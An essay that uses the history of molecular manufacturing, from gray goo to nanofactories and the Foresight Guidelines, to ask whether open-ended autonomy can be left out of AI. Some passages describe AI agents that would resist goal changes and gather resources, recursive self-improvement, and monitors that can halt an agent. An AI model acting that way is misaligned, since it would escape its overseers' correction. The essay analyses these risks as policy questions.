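# Can dangerous autonomy be designed out of AI without losing the capability? The nanotechnology precedent

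## The argument from nanotechnology to AI

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building things with very small machines that would place molecules one by one under program control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) under the name nanotechnology, a word now also used for work with coatings and fine particles. Drexler at first pictured microscopic machines that copied themselves, and he warned that they might escape control and destroy life on Earth. Further study persuaded him that such machines were unnecessary, because a nanofactory, a fixed desktop-scale factory, could make the same products. He later turned to artificial intelligence and proposed that it could surpass human ability without what many people fear most about it, a single powerful agent pursuing its own goals. Whether the nanotechnology case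 supports his proposal for AI depends on what was dangerous in each and how much capability would be lost by removing it.

### The assembler and gray goo

Drexler's 1986 proposal centres on a machine called the assembler. He described a box supporting a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions and sends signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in fuel and groups of atoms, the arm moves each group into position, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure. Drexler cited living cells as evidence that something like it was possible, because their ribosomes already build proteins from coded instructions.

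A single assembler might handle a million atoms a second, which is far too slow to make anything a person could pick up. Useful products need enormous numbers of assemblers working together, so Drexler proposed to have assemblers build more assemblers. Given materials, energy and a tape with the right instructions, an assembler system could build another one like itself.

Drexler estimated that a complete copying system, with several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, such a system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. Because each copy also makes copies, the population would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ machines, which is about 68.7 billion.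 If only the first machine did the copying, it would make 36 copies in that time. On his figures, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if their supply of chemicals had not run out long before.

That last condition separates the useful case from the dangerous one. In a factory vat, growth stops when the supplies stop, and an operator can then reprogram the assemblers to make something else. Drexler's example was a rocket engine that grows in a tank in under a day with almost no human attention and has less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one. A free-living replicator, a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment without outside help, would have no such limit on its growth because it could find its own supplies.

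Drexler compared free-living replicators with the organisms they would compete against. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could consume almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in the field already called this the gray goo problem, a name meant to emphasize that replicators could win an evolutionary contest and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass. Nuclear war requires large amounts of special hardware and rare isotopes, but a single replicating speck made of ordinary elements would be enough to destroy the biosphere. Drexler therefore concluded that certain accidents with replicating assemblers must never happen.

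Drexler meant the grey goo scenario as a caution for enthusiasts. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he recalled fearing that the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits that it would overlook the risks. He still thought it right to have raised them, but he wished he had picked a less catchy name and had described desktop factories sooner.

### Agents and open-ended goals

The chapter of *Engines of Creation* that introduces gray goo opens by presenting both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats. Drexler wrote that advanced AI systems might accumulate enough knowledge and power to displace human beings, depending on the systems' natures and goals.

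The kind of AI that prompts this worry is now called an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. A translation program, by contrast, translates a page and stops. An agent repairing software looks at the code, tries a change, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to try next. It may also search the web, send messages or spend money. Many current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and a task. A system's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human approval.

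Many agents give little cause for worry. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk on his AI proposal, Drexler (2018) was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by that standard, but its task ends at the destination. Open-ended goals, which have no limit of time, resources or scope, are a deeper worry. Drexler's example was a system that learns by trial and reward, has the goal of maximizing money, and can read from and write to the internet with no checks in place. Its task never ends because more money is always possible, and almost any plan for getting it goes better if the system keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern, in which quite different final goals lead to the same intermediate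 ones, instrumental convergence.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that this reasoning applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about such goals without acting on them. If he is right, the danger comes from a particular way of organizing intelligence rather than from intelligence alone, and engineers might hope to remove the danger while keeping the intelligence.

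AI also has a counterpart to copying. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. If each successor were better at this than the one before, ability could compound in roughly the way replicators multiply, and people might have little time to notice that something had gone wrong.

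### Forgoing, guarding and designing out

When a technology has a dangerous property, people can forgo the technology, build it and guard it, or design a version without that property. Drexler considered all three options in 1986.

Drexler thought that every way he could think of to forgo these technologies would fail. A researcher who abstains leaves the work to others, and a country that bans it lets some less scrupulous state take the lead. A worldwide treaty looked more promising to him, but it would be hard to decide what to ban, because biochemistry shades into nanotechnology, and ordinary computing into AI, by small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits. Inspection would also be harder than for reactors and weapons systems, which are fairly large, because replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Suppression by force would mean conquering nuclear-armed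 states and then monitoring the whole world indefinitely. He did think selective delay could be useful for postponing particular threats until defences were ready.

Guarding means accepting that the dangerous thing exists and putting something between it and the world, so safety lasts only as long as that safeguard works. Drexler proposed multiple walls, laboratories in space, and a thumb-sized "sealed assembler laboratory" in which anyone could experiment. Its working space would be no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that burned the contents. He also proposed "active shields" against replicators that somebody else had released. These were defensive nanomachines that would work rather like white blood cells.

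To design out the danger, engineers could give a replicator a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on synthetic "vitamins" that nature does not supply. Since they would be starting from scratch, they could leave out the survival skills that evolution has built into living cells, along with the capacity to evolve. Drexler also described limited assemblers, which would follow fixed programs to make houses, cars or toothbrushes and could make nothing else. He expected these measures to work well against accidents, but he called theft and deliberate abuse a different and greater problem because designers would face intelligent opponents.

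The line between guarding against dangerous autonomy and designing it out is harder to draw for AI. Requiring a person to approve each purchase an agent makes is a guard, and so is a second program that watches the agent and can halt it, because the agent would act without them. A translation program that has no means of acting and no goal beyond translating the next passage lacks autonomy by design. Training an agent to keep to modest goals is hard to classify, because the training may have removed a dangerous tendency or only hidden it.

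Neither kind of measure deals with every danger. By 2004 Drexler thought the main risk of nanotechnology was what people would choose to do with it under economic and strategic competition. In his 2018 talk, he likewise worried more about human decision makers using AI than about AI systems acting on their own. The comparison between the two technologies concerns machines that run out of control, and a nanofactory that stays under control could still make weapons for its owner.

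### The parallel

Drexler never really lost interest in AI. *Engines of Creation* already mentions a scheme for automated engineering in which many simple programs would sell one another specialized services, with no humanlike mind in charge. Around 1990 he discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who had chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, which by his own account took him decades. The result was Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources.

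In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (12 January 2019), Richard Ngo noted that Drexler had come to advocate atomically precise manufacturing instead of self-replicating nanomachines. Ngo saw clear parallels with Drexler's later contrast between AI services and a recursively self-improving superintelligence. Peter McCluskey made a similar comparison in *Drexler on AI Risk* (30 January 2019), writing that nanofactories remove the "self-" from self-replication and AI services remove it from recursive self-improvement.

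The gloss is a good one because it shows that both proposals keep the growth in capability but remove the self-contained thing that grows. Nanofactories can still help to make better nanofactories, though no machine in them copies itself on its own. Likewise, in Drexler's account of AI, automation speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI. Drexler called this recursive improvement too, but of a technology base, and he contrasted it with the older picture of an agent striving to make itself more capable. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI as already accelerating its own development in this distributed way.

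Neither Ngo nor McCluskey treated the resemblance as proof. Ngo was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. McCluskey saw the resemblance as a sign of how Drexler had formed his views, but said it does not suggest much about who is right.

### Six premises

For the nanotechnology case to support a conclusion about AI, something like the following has to hold.

1. In nanotechnology, developers could leave out the dangerous property, free-living self-replication, and keep the productive power.
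2. Leaving it out cost them little.
3. They left it out by choice.
4. Developers can leave open-ended autonomy out of AI in the same way.
5. What remains delivers most of the value.
6. Competition will not put the autonomy back.

If all six are true, AI developers can keep most of the benefit of capable systems without giving them open-ended autonomy, and can expect that to last.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim that has so far been worked out only on paper. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) reported that a committee of the US National Research Council had reviewed his technical analysis. The committee found that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems could be calculated in theory but "not predicted with confidence". The choice between replicators and factories was therefore a choice between designs that nobody could build at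 the time.

Premises 2 and 3 are slightly in tension. Drexler claimed in 2006 that tiny self-replicating machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop-scale systems would be far simpler. The more this is true, the less anyone gave up by choosing the factory, and the less we can learn from that choice about how developers behave when safety requires a large sacrifice.

Premise 4 extends the argument to AI, and it depends heavily on the words "in the same way". An engineer who wants a machine that cannot copy itself in the wild knows roughly which abilities to omit. Open-ended autonomy in AI may also depend on identifiable parts that a developer can omit, or it may tend to come with general competence. Premise 6 adds a condition about time, because a careful developer's restrained system is not enough if a rival then gains by adding what was left out. McCluskey found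 the incentives less clear for AI than for nanotechnology. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the later essays, lists questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents even with powerful non-agents available.

Evidence about AI alone might show that premises 4 to 6 are true, even if the history in premises 1 to 3 turned out to be wrong. The precedent would then add nothing to the argument, but the prospects for AI without open-ended autonomy would be no worse.

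### What would count as most of the value

"Value" is the vaguest word in the list, and premise 5 means little unless it specifies what the restrained system is compared with. Even a modest tool does well compared with having no AI, so the relevant comparison is with an autonomous agent of the same underlying ability.

One workable test is to take the jobs people would otherwise give such an agent, weight each by the value of its result, and estimate how much of the total value a system could deliver if it performed only bounded tasks and left the consequential decisions to people. Its quality, price and delay would have to be acceptable to users. "Most" would mean clearly more than half of the value, and would have to include major areas such as scientific research, medicine and engineering, since these are a large part of the case for building very capable AI. A system that could do nine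 out of ten jobs but contribute nothing to research would fail.

Drexler's own claim is stronger than premise 5. In Ngo's summary, systems of AI services would perform large-scale tasks "just as well or better" than unified autonomous AI, so there would be little demand for the latter. Premise 5 can hold even if using the services takes noticeably more human time. McCluskey gave the example of a cure for cancer. People would divide the problem into narrower goals, with a good deal of AI help, and check that each was compatible with human welfare, rather than give an AI system the whole problem and wait for the answer. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by anything from hours to months, and that most people would accept the delay in exchange for lower risk. By the test above, premise 5 would still hold with a delay of that size.

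It might make premise 6 false. Patients may accept a wait of some weeks in exchange for safety, but a company racing a competitor to the same drug might not. A loss of a tenth of the value is small by the standard of premise 5, but it may be enough to decide which company wins the market.

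## How molecular manufacturing was redesigned without free-living replicators

Premises 1 and 2 are that developers could leave free-living self-replication out of molecular manufacturing, keep its productive power, and lose little by doing so. The most compact case for both is *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a four-page paper that Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. They argued that a manufacturing system could still grow exponentially, doubling its own capacity quickly and cheaply, even if nothing in it could move about, live off natural resources or evolve.

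### From the assembler to the nanofactory

The assembler Drexler proposed in 1986 was self-contained. It carried a fabricator (the arm and tools that do the building), a computer with the plans for another assembler, and whatever it needed to navigate. Drexler had modeled it on living cells, and a bacterium carries much the same equipment. The nanofactory uses fabricators that don't carry their own computers or navigation equipment. They sit in fixed rows inside a box, a computer sends them every instruction, and conveyors move parts between stations.

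The idea of molecular manufacturing without free-living replicators goes back to *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book on molecular machinery. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, compares the machines inside a molecular factory to the conveyor belts and robots in an ordinary one. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

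The shift away from small self-replicating systems was gradual. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), Drexler offered two designs side by side in the early 1990s, one in which a small unit copied itself and another in which a whole factory did. His *Nanosystems* includes a "minimal assembler" with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Drexler wrote in 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing "began discarding" small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, but Freitas and Merkle were still working on a small assembler of their own that year.

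### A trillion fabricators

Assemblers and nanofactories face the same problem of scale. A fabricator that places a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler assumed in 1986, places about 3 × 10¹³ atoms in a year. If they are carbon, they weigh about 0.6 nanograms. Phoenix (2003) pointed out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single gram would take more than a billion years at that speed. Making a kilogram a year therefore requires about 10¹² fabricators, and nobody could make a trillion machines one at a time. Doubling solves the problem. One fabricator makes a second, the two make two more, and after 40 rounds there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹².

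The doubling example in *Engines of Creation* follows the same curve, and its figures are correct. At Drexler's 1,000 seconds per copy, 40 doublings would take about 11 hours. If his billion-atom machines consist mostly of carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, and the whole population after ten hours would weigh little more than a milligram. It would reach a ton after 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

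Useful production needs only the early part of that curve. A factory could stop at 40 or 60 doublings and still make whatever its owner wanted.

Fabricators working separately would produce only specks, so the nanofactory designs use convergent assembly to make one large object. In this scheme, which Merkle developed, small parts join to form larger parts, which join to form still larger ones. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator builds a block 200 nanometres wide, about its own size. Robots join eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, larger robots join eight of those cubes, and so on. After 19 stages, the cube is 2¹⁹ (524,288) times as wide as the original block, or 10.5 centimetres across. It contains 8¹⁹ blocks, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Each fabricator contributes one block per cycle, so the factory needs at least that many fabricators, which takes 57 doublings from a single one.

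According to Freitas and Merkle, Phoenix calculated that a tabletop version measuring 1 by 1 by 0.5 metres might weigh 10 kilograms or less without its coolant, make 4 kilograms of diamond-like material in three hours, and copy itself in as little as twelve hours. Nobody had built a fabricator, so Phoenix assumed one existed and asked what engineers could do with it. His answer supports premise 1 only on that assumption.

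### Copying with outside help

A nanofactory that duplicates itself in twelve hours is self-replicating under the definition in J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, which covers any system that makes every kind of machine it contains, even when its materials, energy and instructions all come from outside. Hall also borrowed a distinction between replication and reproduction from the computer scientist Moshe Sipper. Replication can be completely planned, with no variation, whereas reproduction involves an exchange of genetic information or some other source of variation, which allows a population to evolve.

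Phoenix and Drexler gave copying that depends on outside help a separate name, autoproduction. Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, reported that they used the term for machines that duplicate under a stream of instructions from an external computer. Their example is a blacksmith, who can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set of the same tools. A second smith can then use that set to make a third. The number of tools could keep doubling, but the tools can't be copied without a smith, iron and fuel.

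Free-living replicators differ from other replicators in degree, because everything that copies itself needs something from outside. A bacterium is free-living because the sugar or other food it needs is common in nature, whereas the purified feedstock, electrical power and instruction file that a manufacturing system needs are not.

Phoenix assumed a fabricator that could make parts from feedstock and assemble them into devices about as complex as itself. It could make another fabricator if somebody sent it the right instructions and chemicals, and the first factory would be built this way. The redesign therefore leaves fabricators able to make copies, but removes what they would need to do so on their own, which is enough to satisfy premise 1.

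### What a free-living replicator needs

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology drew up a list of what gray goo would require, which Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes in full. Five capabilities would have to fit into one very small package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell, to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them
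- metabolism, to break down whatever chemicals it finds into simple feedstock
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into more machinery

A fabricator in a nanofactory needs only the last of these. Leaving out the others also makes it a better machine for manufacturing.

A machine that moves freely needs propulsion, sensors, and a way to work out where it is. Phoenix's design uses almost no sensors. Every fabricator and robot stays where the builders put it, so the computer can send a fixed sequence of motions. Because the layout repeats, the computer can control an enormous number of fabricators by repeating the instructions for one.

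Blueprints and computers take up a lot of room in a molecular-scale replicator. In Drexler's 1986 estimate, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, a simple computer to direct the copying made up around two-thirds of the replicator. In a factory, thousands of fabricators can share one computer.

Metabolism may be the hardest capability to supply. In a factory, pure feedstock arrives dissolved in the cooling fluid, but a free-living machine would have to take apart leaves, wood and flesh, which would not contain the elements in the proportions it needed. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) compared the composition of proposed nanomachines with that of living matter and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need, and waiting for enough of it could make copying as much as 41 times slower, although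 a different design might use less. Finally, every free-living machine would have to build its own shell, while a factory needs only one casing.

Some of these omissions are easier to reverse than others. Giving a nanofactory a metabolism would require inventing new machinery, but its blueprints are only a file, which the factory's computer must hold whenever the factory makes a duplicate. Most of the protection comes from the missing hardware. That is a reason for caution about AI, where the missing part may be software.

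Freitas wrote in 2000 mainly to estimate how fast a free-living replicator could destroy the biosphere, which he called global ecophagy. He started with a single machine of 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited energy and no need to travel, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. He then accounted for limits such as travel time. Machines drifting on the wind from one release point would take about a month to spread around the world, though an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places.

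Heat would be harder to avoid. On Freitas's assumptions, converting living matter into machines would take about 100 million joules per kilogram, and that energy would warm the planet. Replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would cause more warming and be detected sooner. Freitas stressed that this is reassuring only if people are watching and have defences ready.

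He also argued, more importantly for premise 1, that a replicator able to consume the biosphere would require close attention to so many design problems that engineers would be highly unlikely to build one by accident.

### Instructions and materials from outside

Even a small replicating assembler could do without much of its independence. In the broadcast architecture, one central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive and store no plans. Freitas and Merkle trace its use in nanotechnology to *Nanosystems*, where Drexler suggested sending the signals as pressure changes that each device would convert into motion. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without holding the plans for them.

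Freitas and Merkle chose to control their own assembler with an external signal, and they give three advantages of this design. The part that has to be copied becomes smaller and simpler, operators can switch the whole population to a new product at once, and a constructor cut off from the signal can do nothing.

The vitamin architecture applies the same idea to materials. The machine depends on a part, fuel or chemical that only people can supply, like the synthetic "vitamins" of *Engines of Creation*.

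Zyvex, a Texas company where Freitas and Merkle both worked, combined the two architectures in a design for much larger machines, tens or hundreds of micrometres across. Freitas and Merkle describe it as starting with a single robot arm on a flat surface. The arm picks up tiny prefabricated parts, which technicians have laid out in exact positions, and assembles a second arm on a facing surface. The two arms then build two more, and the number keeps doubling until both surfaces are full. The arms cannot make their own parts, and they depend on outside sources for power, instructions and some of their movement. Each arm can only rotate about two axes and grip, while the surfaces slide in three directions and carry all the arms with them. Here too the dependent machine is simpler, because an arm with the full range of motion would be harder to build.

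Replicator designs can vary in many more ways than these two architectures show. Freitas and Merkle list 137 design properties, grouped into 12 main dimensions, so "self-replicating" covers a very wide range of machines. They call a replicator inherently safe if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. They think designers can achieve this by restricting several dimensions together, including how independently the machine is controlled, what it can feed on, whether it can move and whether its design can change.

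*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* expresses less confidence. It argues that even with the broadcast architecture, the whole system still self-replicates at some level, so a defect in whatever restrains that replication could be disastrous, much as cancer is in a body.

The objection has some force against an assembler restrained only by the broadcast. If such a machine could otherwise survive in the wild, its safety would depend on nobody else learning to send the signals. The objection is much weaker against a fabricator that also lacks a metabolism, a shell and any way to move. A fault in its control system might ruin a batch of products or make the factory build too many fabricators, but it would not give them the machinery they lack.

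### Efficiency or safety

The engineers involved gave different reasons for the change. Foresight Institute attributed it to efficiency and said the "logic of the technology" led away from the biological model. Freitas and Merkle made safety an explicit requirement for any acceptable assembler or nanofactory.

Hall compared rates of growth rather than risks. The time a machine takes to copy itself is the number of assembly operations needed to build it, divided by the number of working units times the speed of each. Adding a second identical arm doubles both the building speed and the amount to build, so the copying time stays the same. Specialized machines can shorten it, because a device that makes only gears can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. Hall calculated how long each of two extreme cases would take to grow until it could place 10²⁰ atoms a second, enough to make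 products of visible size.

| | Simple arm with broadcast instructions | System of specialized mills |
|---|---|---|
| Size in atoms | 10 million | 2 trillion |
| Atoms placed per second | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Time to copy itself | 28 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| Doublings needed | 60 | 17 |
| Total time | 69 days | 34 milliseconds |

Hall was deliberately exploring the limits of what might be possible, so the milliseconds are not a forecast. The important result is the size of the gap. Small self-copying arms are still useful at the beginning. A single arm would need over 600 years to build the mill system, but if it first copied itself for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 arms could finish the job in about three weeks in total. After that, there would be no reason to make more arms.

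Hall concluded that a design modelled on bacteria, with units floating freely in a nutrient solution, was "likely not optimal". He preferred units attached to one another and to a common surface, so that the system as a whole could copy itself without any single unit having to do so. This goes further than premise 2, which allows for a small loss, because on Hall's figures the self-contained replicator is the less efficient design.

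The historical record mostly supports this. When Drexler introduced broadcast instructions in *Nanosystems*, the advantage he gave was that they "can simplify molecular manufacturing systems". Engineers could give up self-copying so easily because, as Merkle remarked in *Nanotechnology and Medicine*, it was only a means to low cost, and a device that could only copy itself would not be worth much.

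Safety mattered more to people who kept designing small replicators, and they rarely had to choose between safety and simplicity. Zyvex described its system as "both simpler and safer" in a late-1990s text that Freitas and Merkle reproduce.

Drexler had a reason to play down the danger in 2004. Public alarm about gray goo was getting in the way of the discussion he wanted, so it suited him to call the scenario obsolete. But he did not invent the efficiency argument for that purpose, since *Nanosystems* was already twelve years old and Hall's analysis was also earlier. Most likely, the designers arrived at the factory because it was efficient, and safety was a welcome result that they later came to emphasize. That supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3.

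None of the machines compared here has been built. The New Atlantis reported that none of the US government's nanotechnology research money had gone to the kind Drexler proposed, even for basic exploratory experiments. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* still treats nanotechnology as a future stage of industrial growth, after fully autonomous robot factories.

A more specific doubt came up in the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a post about why the assemblers Drexler had expected within 30 years never arrived. One commenter, whose doctoral work used scanning tunnelling microscopes to image and move single atoms, had found atoms sticky and erratic. The commenter said that rigid machinery driven by large amounts of energy will sooner or later react with something unintended and break, so working nanotechnology would have to be much more like life, with parts drifting into place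 by diffusion. Others replied that a sealed, very cold enclosure could keep contaminants out, and that a factory could tolerate errors if it made new parts faster than old ones failed.

If the commenter is right, the efficiency argument loses much of its support, because Hall and Phoenix both assumed that rigid, orderly machinery would work. It would no longer be obvious that the safest design was also the most efficient. That alone would not make free-living replicators the best design, though. A ribosome, for example, works by diffusion in water, yet it takes its instructions from elsewhere and cannot copy itself alone.

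### Who might build one anyway

Drexler wrote in 2004 that there was "no incentive" to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. This seems right for ordinary manufacturing, but space may be an exception. A NASA study, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), proposed "seed" factories that would travel to other worlds and multiply there, so that people could explore and use space without straining the Earth's resources. Delivering feedstock to the Moon is expensive, so a machine that could use local rock instead would be very valuable.

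Even there, full independence might not be necessary. The study considered a lunar factory that workers on Earth would operate by remote control, supplying the information it needed to replicate. Being able to extract minerals from lunar soil would also not enable a machine to use a forest as raw material. But the example does show that leaving out self-sufficiency is a small sacrifice only when suppliers are nearby.

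An attacker may not care about efficiency, so somebody might still build a dangerous replicator even if it is inefficient and unnecessary. Freitas accepted that gray goo had essentially no military or commercial value, but he thought somebody might use it for blackmail, or build it for the challenge, as people write computer viruses. He therefore wanted a legal ban on the most dangerous kinds of replicator, with safer kinds permitted under regulation. Phoenix and Drexler also wrote that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, and the voluntary Foresight Guidelines had already ruled out replicators able to copy themselves in a natural environment.

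Phoenix and Drexler considered deliberately built weapons a much greater concern than runaway replication, because weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and more likely to attract investment. They therefore thought the dangers of molecular manufacturing should be studied mainly as problems of military competition and arms control. Rincon reported their concern that nanofactories could produce new weapons in unprecedented quantities and set off an arms race.

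Phoenix's figures imply that if a factory can duplicate itself in twelve hours, and feedstock and power keep pace, one factory becomes about a million in ten days. At 4 kilograms every three hours each, those factories would produce more than 30,000 tons a day of whatever their owners chose, even though none of their fabricators could work outside the factory.

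## The voluntary guidelines and whether they were ever tested

Premise 3 is that developers chose to leave free-living self-replication out of nanotechnology. The move from assemblers to nanofactories is poor evidence for this, because nanofactories were also more efficient. Better evidence would be a rule that the field adopted because of the danger and kept even when it could have gained by breaking it. The field has adopted such a rule. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code dating from 1999, forbid any replicator that could copy itself in the wild, but so far nobody has been in a position to gain by breaking them.

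### The Monterey workshop

The Guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999, sponsored by the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. They modeled the Guidelines on the safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and hoped that organizations funding research would adopt them. After more than a year of discussion and revision, the Foresight Institute published version 3.7 for open review in June 2000.

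The guidelines' central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the technical rules are ways to ensure this. A device might depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", or on broadcast instructions. Its control signals might run through the whole machine so that no part works alone, and it might be set to stop working after a certain date.

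The Guidelines also aim to prevent evolution, which could undo such safeguards over many generations. Living things evolve because a copying error usually leaves most of the genetic instructions readable, so the offspring differs slightly from its parent and occasionally does better. The Guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy would then have no usable instructions, and natural selection would have no working variants to favour. According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it against viruses.

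Under other rules, developers should make replicating systems traceable, and the systems should generate audit trails. Only those who have agreed to the Guidelines should receive the means of developing molecular manufacturing, although anyone could buy products that satisfied the rules. Governments and companies that refuse to comply should, if possible, find it harder to get intellectual property, technology and customers.

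The wording is firmer in some places than in others. Replicators "must not" be able to copy themselves in the wild, but evolution within a manufacturing system is only "discouraged", as is mutation outside a sealed laboratory. Dyson still thought the guidelines were a bit too cautious and expected people to relax them with experience, as they had relaxed the rules for genetic engineering.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

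The workshop participants were still debating whether their draft was ready to publish when *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in Wired in April 2000. Its author, Bill Joy, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a policy he called relinquishment.

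Joy had read *Engines of Creation* years earlier and felt calm about the future afterward. He lost interest when physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 he heard that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and he went back to the book. This time Drexler's safeguards seemed naive to him. He thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

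Much of Joy's case is about incentives. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure. Joy was struck by the history of the atomic bomb, which American scientists set out to build because they feared Hitler would get one first. They carried on after Germany surrendered, and he thought the most likely reason was momentum.

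Joy also distrusted the active shields that Drexler had proposed, because a system able to hunt down replicators throughout the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system can attack the body. He therefore saw no realistic choice except to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The inventor Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Reynolds (2003), one of the Monterey participants, gave the fullest answer in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. He pointed out that Drexler had tried a private form of relinquishment, keeping quiet about nanotechnology when he first saw what it might lead to. Drexler then realized that other people could have the same idea, and later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated its basic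 principles decades before.

Reynolds thought that even a legally binding ban would fail, partly because, as Drexler had argued in 1986, the boundary would be hard to draw and violations hard to detect. The main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, which laboratories often built for themselves. Honest researchers would meanwhile have to wait for officials to approve any work near the boundary.

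His most serious objection was that a ban has to be perfect, because even a few secret projects in rogue states would leave everybody else unable to respond. The Guidelines, which endorsed no treaty, likewise warn that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it.

This is a good argument against banning all of molecular manufacturing, but it also counts against the Guidelines, because a voluntary code is unlikely to bind more people than a ban would. Preferring a code to a ban makes sense only if obeying the code requires so little sacrifice that hardly anyone wants to break it, or if those who obey are far enough ahead to punish the rest by withholding technology. Nanofactories might well satisfy the first condition for ordinary manufacturers, since a free-living replicator would be a worse product, but neither condition would do much to stop somebody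 who wants a weapon.

Foresight invited Joy to a session on the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would charge more for dangerous projects and have a financial reason to inspect them, so developers would pay for some of the risk they created. The published version is milder, saying that insurance discounts "could" reward organizations that certify their compliance.

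Insurance might help with small laboratory accidents, but it is much less suited to the accident Joy feared most, which could destroy the biosphere. Insurers would have no past losses to use in setting a price, and no company could pay for the damage.

### Signatories, scorecards and exceptions

Zyvex became the first company to support the Guidelines, in June 2000. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, said that agencies funding advanced nanotechnology, even military ones, should require a pledge to follow them. Zyvex was not a neutral supporter, because Freitas and Merkle of Zyvex had helped write the Guidelines. In a later edition, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance "difficult".

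Neil Jacobstein, who led much of the revision, had by then tried to make the rules easier to apply. Version 4, which the Foresight Institute published in 2004, turned them into three scorecards. Researchers, companies and governments would each rate their own compliance from 0 to 5 on every item, for a maximum of 40, 40 and 55 points respectively. It also took account of *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, so one item on the researchers' card reads "Molecular manufacturing system designs make no use of self-replicating machines." The rule on evolution was tightened to say that any self-replicating machine should be incapable of evolutionary change.

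One weakness of self-scoring is that nobody checks the score. A score for avoiding self-replicating machines is also informative only if the company could build them. A company making nanoparticles for sunscreen in 2004 could truthfully give itself full marks because it did not know how to make them.

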